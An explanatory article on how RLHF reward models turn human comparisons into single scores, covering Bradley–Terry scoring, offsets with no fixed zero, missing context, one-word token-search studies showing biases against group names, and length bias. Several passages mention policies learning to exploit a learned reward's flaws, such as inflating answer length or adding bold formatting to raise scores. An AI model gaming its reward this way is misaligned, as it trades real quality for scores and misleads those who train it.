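# Scoring language with a single number and no context: what reward models lose when they rate an answer apart from its use

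## What does a reward model score, and what does it not see?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number representing how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal polite. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release made the technique widely known.

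Whether a response is good often depends on who asked, why, and what they will do with the answer. These facts don't affect a reward model's score unless the prompt includes them.

A language model takes in a prompt and produces a response, both made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and each action is the choice of the next token. A reward model returns a single number, called its scalar score.

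### From comparisons to a trained policy

Before the idea was applied to chatbots, Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train software agents to play Atari games. The agents learned from people's choices between clips of play, as Nathan Lambert recounts in his textbook, the *RLHF Book* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts, and the procedure in that paper is still a good guide to how RLHF works.

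The team began with a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. Hired labelers then read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better one. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Comparisons have a practical advantage over absolute scores, which Ziegler and colleagues had found in early experiments that people struggled to give in a consistent, fine-grained way.

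An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token. To build their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took their summarizing model and added a randomly initialized layer with a single output. They then trained the network to give the higher number to the summary the labeler had picked. This number is a score for the whole summary, with no separate scores for its parts.

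In the last step the summarizing model became the policy. It wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The policy did not train on the raw score alone, though. For a post x and a summary y, it received

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that summary, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was at the start costs β × 2.3. On average this penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It deters the policy from collapsing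 onto one way of writing, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

The results explain why the method spread. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with it to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

### The Bradley–Terry model

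Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score, then for a prompt x and responses A and B

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x,A)) / [exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))]

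and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x,A)) leaves

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic sigmoid, σ, turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

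loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and if the scores are equal, it is 0.69. Roitman (2026) shows in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that each comparison produces a correction proportional to 1 − σ(gap). This factor is 0.27 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.73 for the reversed one, so the pairs that the model gets wrong produce the largest corrections.

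When many people judge the same pair of answers, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the one that reproduces the split in their choices. If 73 of 100 judges choose A, that gap is about 1. The scores contain no other information about the 27 who chose B or their reasons. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and says it worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

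### Scores have no fixed zero

Only the gap enters the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take two responses to one prompt with scores of 2 and 1. Add 100 to both, and the scores become 102 and 101, but the gap is still 1, the predicted preference is still 73%, and the loss has not moved. The same holds if every prompt gets a constant of its own:

[r(x,A) + c(x)] − [r(x,B) + c(x)] = r(x,A) − r(x,B).

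Labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, so their choices contain no information about c(x), the offset shared by all responses to prompt x. A score of 5 on one prompt and a score of 3 on another therefore do not show which response people would like better. The offsets are not random, since one network with one set of weights produces every score, but the training data does not determine them.

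Developers often choose the zero point of a reward model's scale themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between prompts as arbitrary as before. For this reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

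Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model over several sets of human comparisons in *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon. The responses people preferred in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, averaged −4.23. The responses people rejected in a dataset of votes from Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots, averaged 12.08. The rejected Arena responses are much longer and may be far better than the preferred HH-RLHF ones, but these scores are not enough to tell whether they are better. Chang and colleagues warn readers to compare scores only within a dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter rule in *RLBFF*, where a score such as −14.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

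The lack of a fixed zero does no harm in much of RLHF, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt gives the policy no reason to favour one of them. It becomes a problem when a procedure compares scores across prompts. Lambert's lecture gives an example from rejection sampling, a simpler technique in which developers generate many responses, keep those with the best scores and train on them. In the example, there are five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response to each prompt is safe. Keeping the best five of all twenty gives the third prompt two places and the fifth prompt none. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt changes no predicted preference, but its four responses then take four of the five places.

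In RLHF, Chang and colleagues lowered the scores of overlong responses only when the raw score was positive. Which long responses they penalized therefore depended partly on where zero happened to fall on the reward scale.

### Where developers still use scalar scores

RLHF no longer dominates the training of language models as it did in 2023. The *RLHF Book* places it alongside two other methods, imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Scalar reward models are still used where such checks can't be. According to Roitman, the Bradley–Terry formulation "dominates current practice" among reward models, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a reward model built on pairwise preferences as the typical way to align a language model with what people want.

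*Rufus-Air* describes eight training stages, the last of which uses RLHF to improve open-ended quality "where no hard verifier exists". The team put RLHF last because a policy can learn to exploit the flaws of a learned reward, and a late stage gives it less time to do so. This stage raised the model's win rate on a benchmark of hard prompts from 83% to 89%, and on creative writing from 39% to 53%, as judged by another language model. The team kept instruction-following prompts out of this stage because their reward model could not reliably assess whether a response met complex constraints.

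Newer alternatives to scalar reward models include generative reward models, which write out their assessments in words. *RRC* (2026) compares the two types on open-ended chat. Another approach asks a language model to judge an answer on each criterion in a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that these separate judgements are still usually combined into a scalar reward. It is hard to tell how much the largest companies rely on any of these methods, because they publish little about their training.

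### Three kinds of context

A reward model does not receive every kind of context. In an example from Lambert's course, an annotator compares two answers about the capital of France. One is just "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer answer, but someone filling in a form would want the shorter one.

**The surrounding text** does reach the model. The x in r(x, y) is the whole prompt, and a prompt can hold a great deal: a document, the earlier turns of a conversation, or standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. Software packs all of this into one sequence of tokens. In the summarization experiments, x was the entire Reddit post. So a complaint that reward models score language "without context" never means that they score it without the prompt. (Whether a reward model makes good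 use of the text it receives is a separate, empirical matter.)

**The asker's situation and purpose** reach the reward model only to the extent that someone has written them down. A person who wants a word for a form can say so, but most people don't explain themselves to a chatbot. Stiennon and colleagues met this problem with summary length. They wrote that a shorter or longer summary might be better, depending on the trade-off someone wants between conciseness and coverage. Their policy had learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation-only model. That lead seems to have come partly from better summarizing and partly from favoring coverage when the prompt didn't specify a trade-off. With length held equal, people still preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time, some 5 points less than without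 that control.

A reward model's input normally omits the judge's standards. Stiennon and colleagues told their labelers to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. This instruction described the summary's use fairly precisely, but the reward model received only the post and the summary. The omission did little damage because the same rule applied to every comparison, so the model could learn it as a constant.

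General-purpose data has no such constant. Wang and colleagues point out that the comment with the most votes is the funniest on some parts of Reddit, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, adds that the score also reflects the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the interface they used to make the choice. Companies write detailed instructions for their labelers, but outsiders rarely see them. Later work calls influences like these hidden context when they affect the judgements but are missing from the model's input.

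*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a minority view in economics that the accuracy of any model of preferences depends on how one defines the task and on its context. The paper observes that RLHF does not reflect this view.

Ziegler and colleagues, who first applied the method to language, recognized this difficulty in a section of their 2019 paper headed "Ambiguous tasks make labeling hard". One summary might be accurate but omit an important point, while another covered everything but repeated itself. Labelers had to weigh such faults against each other, and even honest ones, including the researchers themselves, did so inconsistently. When the researchers chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers on 46%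 of the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues later reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers by training the labelers closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room, but their task was a choice between two options, so guessing would give 50%.

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that collecting and averaging more labels would remove all the practical difficulties. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of ranking it. Two readers may disagree about which fault matters most but still agree that both faults are real.

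## What happens when a reward model scores one-word answers?

A single word, unlike a summary, gives a judge hardly any merits or faults to weigh, so the judge has to guess what the question was for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models each score every token in their vocabularies as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Later work calls this method exhaustive token search.

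Developers tend to treat a reward model as a disposable step in training a policy. The researchers, most of them psychologists at the University of Oxford, thought it deserved study in its own right because it is the most direct encoding of human values in an AI system. An ordinary language model's next-token probabilities are a messier guide to those values. When the team put the same question to Google's Gemma models, many of the top-ranked tokens were words such as "The" and "A".

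### Scoring a whole vocabulary

The ten models came from the January 2025 leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The largest had 27 billion. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3, both openly available language models.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and Llama 3 has about 128,000. These include English words and parts of words, other languages and scripts, fragments of computer code, emoji, blank space, and control tokens, such as those that mark the end of a text. A complete search is practical only for one-token answers, since even Llama 3's smaller vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers. Because the search covers every token, no other one-token answer can score higher than the winner.

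Every token answers the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset c(x) is the same for all of them, and their scores can be compared within one model but not between models. The average score was −30.4 in one model and 16.6 in another, and in a third the scores had a variance below 0.001. The team therefore compared the order in which each model ranked the tokens.

Three of the models came from the developer Ray2333, and the paper compares two of them. The smaller one, built on Gemma 2, gave its highest scores to "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47) and other spellings of "love". Next came "sonder" (4.22), a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. "Wonder", "hope" and "bliss" followed. The other model, built on Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first (3.36), just ahead of "LOVE" (3.25) and "LIFE" (3.20), with "imagination", "opportunity"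 and "discovery" further down. Christian and colleagues interpreted this second list as a more individualistic and active picture of human value.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these gaps into predictions. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scores 0.11 higher than "LOVE", which implies that 53% of judges would choose "freedom". Lower-case "love" scores only 2.28, which is 0.97 below "LOVE". That gap implies that 72% of judges would prefer the word in capitals, a preference that is hard to interpret as an opinion about love.

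The two models differed even more in the answers they scored lowest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and sexual violence, to slurs and to "Hitler". Most of the Llama-based model's lowest-scoring answers were fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse" (−11.4). The team interpreted the first list as a sign of training for harmlessness and the second as a sign of training for helpfulness. But the team noted in a later paper that the developer trained both models on the same preference data, so a difference in the data can't explain the contrast.

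Names for groups of people also appeared near the bottom of both lists. The Llama-based model gave a plural noun for gay people the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. The Gemma-based model gave a plural noun for Black people −9.25, the same score as "pathologist".

The ten models agreed on the top answer more than this pair suggests. Eight ranked some form of "love" first, including four of the six built on Llama. Their next choices differed in stranger ways. One Llama-based model's second choice was the control token that ends a text, which amounts to giving no answer, and its third was "subjective".

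All ten sets of scores had a positive skew, meaning that most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. In Ray2333's Gemma-based model, the tokens that Gemma and Llama share had an average score of −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. "LOVE" scored about seven standard deviations above that average, and the worst token in the vocabulary scored about three below. The skew was slight in one of the large Gemma-based models and strong in several of the Llama-based ones. The team thought this skew might suit RLHF, which pushes a policy toward the highest scores and so depends most on distinctions among good answers.

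### "Best" and "worst"

The team then replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst". They also looked up each word's emotional value in two lists compiled by experts, one of which rates words from −5 to 5.

The "best" and "greatest" prompts produced much the same ranking. For both prompts, positive words scored higher than negative ones, and the scores separated positive words more finely than negative ones. This pattern held in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and nine for "best". With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually.

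People show a similar pattern. In a 1993 experiment that the paper cites, people considered two holidays, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and one with few of either. They tended to choose the first both when asked which to pick and when asked which to cancel. Christian and colleagues therefore worry that reward models may be less able to tell bad responses apart, because labelers nearly always say which response is better rather than which is worse.

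Many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question, and a few, including "sonder", "impossible" and "depends", scored well on both. The scores for one question were therefore not simply the reverse of the scores for the other. "Depends" is a reasonable reply to either question, since neither gives the context needed to answer it.

Adding a token's two scores together shows which tokens do badly on both versions of the question. The bottom of this combined ranking contains code, profanity and many names for groups of people. The lowest twenty tokens for Ray2333's Gemma-based model include words for Germans, Arabs, Asians, Africans, Palestinians, Hispanic people, Jewish people, white people and Black people. The lowest twenty for Ray2333's Llama-based model include "Republicans" and words for Mexicans, Jewish people and gay people.

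The models also gave group names low scores as the worst thing ever, which is what a developer would want. A model that had learned to rate a group as bad should have scored its name highly there, so the low scores for "greatest" look more like a general penalty on naming any group in answer to a question about worth. Christian and colleagues call this effect linguistic erasure and still regard it as a harm, because there are many good reasons to mention a group by name.

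### Common words

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The team tested whether a word's frequency in the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English, predicted its score. Frequency was a significant predictor in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst".

Part of the apparent bias toward common words arises because positive words are more common in English than negative ones and are also better answers to "best". When the team held each word's emotional value constant, frequency still raised the scores in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Emotional value therefore explained most of the apparent bias in the "best" scores. In the "worst" scores the bias was real, and the rarity of negative words had made it look slightly smaller than it was.

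The paper compares this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more the more often they meet them. It suggests that the effect may come from the base model, the language model a reward model is built on. A base model learns to predict likely text, but how likely a word is has no obvious bearing on how good an answer it makes.

### How people rank the same things

The team used EloEverything as a human standard. On this website, visitors see two items from Wikipedia, each with a picture, and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" They can also request more information or skip the pair. The site converts their choices into ratings with the Elo system, originally designed to rank chess players. The dataset held 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users, covering 7,530 items. (The paper gives 7,350 in one place, but only 7,530 fits the stated average of 479.4 comparisons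 per item, since each comparison involves two items.) Coverage was very uneven, with "Evolution" appearing in 3,195 comparisons and the rapper Mac Miller in 6.

Many items, such as "Freedom of the press", are several words long, so the team changed the prompt to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They scored every item as an answer and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the probability that two rankings put a random pair of items in the same order, minus the probability that they put it in opposite orders.

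Between people and models, τ averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. This means an average model agreed with people on the order of just under 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Between models, τ averaged 0.55, or agreement on just under 78% of pairs. The models agreed with one another more than with people, but they still differed a lot. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics.

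The models' rankings matched people's less closely at the bottom than at the top. τ was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. People ranked the Holocaust last, and most models placed it substantially higher.

Some items fell a long way between the human ranking and the average ranking across the models:

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among models |
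|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

"Black people" went from the top 3% of items to the bottom 13%. The words the models ranked highest mostly named feelings and states of mind, such as "Hope" and "Happiness".

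The two sides may not have been answering the same question. "Which do you rank higher?" doesn't specify a standard. Someone who puts gravity and breathing near the top may be thinking about what we could least do without, which is a sensible way to read that question but an odd way to read "greatest ever".

### Explanations for the gap

One explanation the authors give is the "fundamental challenge of assigning a single scalar score to language without full context". A sexual term may be appropriate in a health lesson and wrong in an unwanted message. People can tell these uses apart, but a reward model given only the term must assign both the same score. Training for harmlessness may then lower that score. The authors add that their prompt worsened the problem by encouraging short answers.

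They offer this as one of "many possible explanations" and did not test it. Testing it would have meant scoring the same items with and without surrounding context, to see whether the models' ranking moved toward the human one.

Other factors could also explain some of the gap between people and models. The users of EloEverything were volunteers, not a representative sample of any population, and had no incentive to answer truthfully. They could also follow their personal tastes, and they saw pictures, a kind of context the models lacked. But these factors cannot explain why models disagree with one another, or why group names scored so low in the first experiment, which involved no human raters.

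The paper also suggests that models which learn about value only from text may miss what comes from having a body. That explanation would fit "Breathing" and "Gravity" better than "Electronics".

Training data is a stronger alternative explanation for the scores of group names. If these names appear mostly in unsafe replies that labelers rejected, a reward model may learn that the names themselves are bad. Hate-speech detectors have shown the same fault, wrongly flagging text because it contained words like "Muslim" or "mosque". This explanation fits the group names and the sexual terms well, but not the gravity result. Christian and colleagues could not check it because developers document their training data poorly. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined public preference datasets and found that text in African American Language is rare in them, but this does not show whether names of groups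 cluster in rejected replies.

The training-data and missing-context explanations can both be true. A word might get a low score because of the contexts in which labelers usually saw it, then keep that score when it appears alone. The published data do not separate the two explanations.

Reward models also treat groups differently when the answers are not single words. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared their scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's answers overall depended mainly on the model. The ranking of groups by closeness of match varied less between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and the closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. On tests of stereotyping,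 however, different models showed different stereotypes. The survey comparison measures whose opinions a reward model matches, not how it scores a group's name.

Some score differences between groups do not affect training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used a more recent reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, to score identical responses while changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. Scores were about 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This difference is another offset c(x), and the paper points out that a constant difference does not affect a training method that compares responses only within one prompt. That reasoning does not apply to the low scores in the one-word experiment, because there the group names competed with other answers to the same prompt.

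### What the base model contributes

These explanations reveal little about why reward models differ from one another. The 2025 paper measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens, then looked for features that similar models shared. The base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation. The best-fitting combination added the models' places on the RewardBench leaderboard and accounted for 80%, but nearly all the weight fell on the leaderboard (a coefficient of 0.69, against 0.05 for the base model). These factors were difficult to separate because there were only ten models, and three of them were large, Gemma-based and at the top of the group.

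*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a cleaner experiment. The researchers pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the sample of text it learns from. They then turned each of the five into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes.

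On held-out examples like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy at summarization averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds had to choose the best of 16 new responses to a prompt, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. These disagreements were substantial, since reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen response markedly lower than the model that had chosen it did. The gap was smaller between models that shared a pretraining run, and larger models did not eliminate it.

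Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data determine how a reward model behaves on familiar examples but not how it behaves elsewhere. More comparisons of the right kind could fix this. An underspecified preference is a different problem, in which the prompt leaves open which answer is better, so the judges would still be answering different questions however many comparisons were collected.

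Changing the seed produces differences with no particular direction, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the differences between Llama and Gemma do have one. Their follow-up tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts. The team made 27 positive prompts by combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. The 27 negative prompts used "worst", "most bad" and "most terrible".

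They then sorted words with a dictionary that psychologists built around two basic dimensions of value. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "success" and "freedom". Communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family".

For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. For negative prompts the differences reversed, as expected if they reflect the value assigned to the words. The effect was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the groups' averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation). Both groups favoured communion among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but to different degrees. Gemma-based models had on average 5 words of communion and none of agency, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

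A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less clear results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed for negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a moral outlook. Llama-based models, for example, ranked words about authority higher both as the best thing and as the worst.

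### Tracing the difference to pretraining

To find where the split between agency and communion began, the team compared the probabilities that two language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. The split appeared both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions, which had not been trained on any preference data.

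They then used a piece of algebra to search the whole vocabulary. Under the penalized reward that RLHF uses, the policy that does best on average is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

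The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is another offset that cancels when we compare answers. The formula therefore works in reverse. For any two language models, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one into the other, even if nobody trained one from the other.

Used directly, this ratio produces nonsense, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever output. If p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token, the team instead used

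½ (p + q) (log q − log p),

which counts a difference only where at least one model gives the token a real chance. They checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure put all ten at the top.

When they applied it to the reward that would turn the small Gemma into the small Llama, "Freedom" ranked first among the 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap tended to grow with model size. It is striking that the same two words stood out, since the method ranked the whole vocabulary.

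### How much preference data removes it

Finally, the team trained new reward models on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, with identical data and settings, and ran the exhaustive search every 1,000 steps to track the difference during training.

During training on about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, one of the developers in the original ten, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then leveled off well short of zero. The models moved toward each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for "choice" and lowering them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

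The amount of data mattered more than its source. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data brought the two models closer, and roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference. That figure applies only to these two base models and these two dimensions. When the team added reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, the gap between Qwen and Llama remained even with the most data. On the Skywork data, that gap seemed, if anything, to widen.

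Ray2333's models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings. These models are therefore weak evidence of what that much data would do under ordinary training.

The way a reward model is trained may explain why the base model has so much influence. A reward model starts as a language model and changes only through training on labelers' choices, and presumably very few labelers have ever had to choose between "love" and "freedom" as complete answers. The training loss therefore does almost nothing directly to set the difference between those two scores. The difference comes from how the network generalizes, which depends on what it learned in pretraining.

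This gives the missing-context explanation some indirect support. Nobody can say whether love or freedom is the better answer without knowing what the asker wants, and on such a question the models' scores followed their base models. But all 54 prompts were versions of the same question without context, so the follow-up can't show whether adding context would have made the models' scores agree. A larger or better-chosen set of preferences might have made them agree without added context.

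A word's score on its own also may not carry over to longer text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated tokens found only in African American Vernacular English than to those found only in Standard American English. But the models penalized whole passages of reasoning in African American Vernacular English, and the penalties varied with the task and the model.

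## Why does a demand for short answers make the scores less informative?

In a sentence, a reader can usually tell whether the writer is using a name for a group of people to teach, praise, insult or quote. A reward model that receives only the name, without that context, has to return one number for all of these uses.

### One score for several uses

Take an invented example. A term is worth +2 when a lesson uses it and −4 when someone uses it as abuse, on the same scale as a reward model's scores. If 70% of its uses are educational, its average worth is

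0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.2

and the variance, the average squared distance from that figure, is

0.7 × (2 − 0.2)² + 0.3 × (−4 − 0.2)² = 7.56.

A score of 0.2 is 1.8 points too low for the lesson and 4.2 points too high for the insult. With that score, the term would also rank below a bland word worth 0.5 in every use, even though the term is the better choice 70% of the time.

The average also depends on which uses the training data happens to contain. If 80% of the term's appearances there are abusive, the average falls to

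0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2.8.

The term is still worth +2 in a lesson, and only the mix of uses in the training data has changed. Without context, the score has to depend on that mix, so missing context and skewed training data could together produce the low scores for names of groups in the one-word experiment.

A full sentence shows which use is meant. In this example, if the sentence clearly belongs to a lesson, the right score is +2 whatever the mix of uses, and the spread disappears. Real sentences are less clear because people disagree about irony and quoted slurs, but they still rule out most other uses.

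The arithmetic simplifies what a reward model does. Training fits the model to people's choices between responses, but the Bradley–Terry model does not turn those choices into exactly this average. Labelers also rarely see one-word answers, so the scores for those answers have to come from what the network learned from longer text.

### Replies unlike the training data

One-word replies are also far shorter than most replies in a reward model's training data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied length bias, the tendency of a reward model to score longer replies higher regardless of merit. It used three sets of comparisons, with replies averaging 45, 169 and 236 tokens.

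In their reward models, the correlation between length and score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. On the dataset of long answers to questions, which average 169 tokens, RLHF more than doubled the length of the policy's answers, from 100 tokens to 230. When the team compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then trained another policy without a reward model, rewarding it only for coming close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the reward model.

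Those results describe reward models from 2023, and some newer models are biased against long answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of about the same length, and a correct answer padded to 477 words. An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded. An older model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when choosing training data to remove the preference for length.

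The direction of length bias can even differ between tests of the same model. Skywork's newer Llama-based reward model was one of those that overcorrected on the mathematics problems, but its scores on a general benchmark still rose with length (a correlation of 0.27). Length bias can still distort training. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

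Length bias is hard to remove because length sometimes matters to the reader. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

We can't reliably predict from this how a reward model treats a single word, because even the shortest answers in the mathematics test averaged well over a hundred words. A simple length bias also can't explain why one token outranks another in an exhaustive token search. Every candidate has the same length, so a penalty for brevity would lower all their scores equally, much as the offset c(x) does. Such a penalty could have affected the comparison with EloEverything, where the items averaged 2.1 words and some were much longer.

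The bigger problem is probably that a single word is so unlike the data reward models are trained on. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained often disagreed even about ordinary summaries and chat replies, which are much closer to that data.

Another result from the 2025 paper suggests how unstable scores are for replies this short. Christian and colleagues looked for high-scoring replies of more than one token, using an automated search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to raise its score. They ran it on Ray2333's Gemma-based model with the original "greatest thing" prompt. One of the highest-scoring short strings was "LOVE" between the double asterisks that mark bold type. It scored 9.05, while "LOVE" alone had scored 4.56.

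The two scores are comparable because the prompt is the same. The gap between them implies that 99% of judges would prefer the version with asterisks. Adding the asterisks changed the score almost ten times as much as replacing one admired thing with another, "LOVE" with "wonder" (4.09). Chatbot replies are full of bold type, so the asterisks may make the answer look more like the replies in the training data.

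### No room to qualify an answer

A person who hears "What is the greatest thing ever?" can ask "For whom?" or say that it depends on what the question means. A demand for one word rules out nearly all such replies, and the high-scoring "depends" is about the closest a single token can come to one.

The team also dropped "in one word" from the prompts, asked the same reward model "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?", and searched for longer replies that scored well. Replies stressing that the question is subjective did well on both. For "best", one of these scored 9.34, close behind a reply praising "authentic Love" at 9.68. For "worst", a reply that called the matter never measurable and much debated scored 7.52.

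This small demonstration used one reward model and a handful of runs. Some runs started from a sentence that already described the question as subjective, which gave the search a head start. But the run that produced the reply scoring 7.52 started from a meaningless row of x's, so the starting sentence can't explain all the results.

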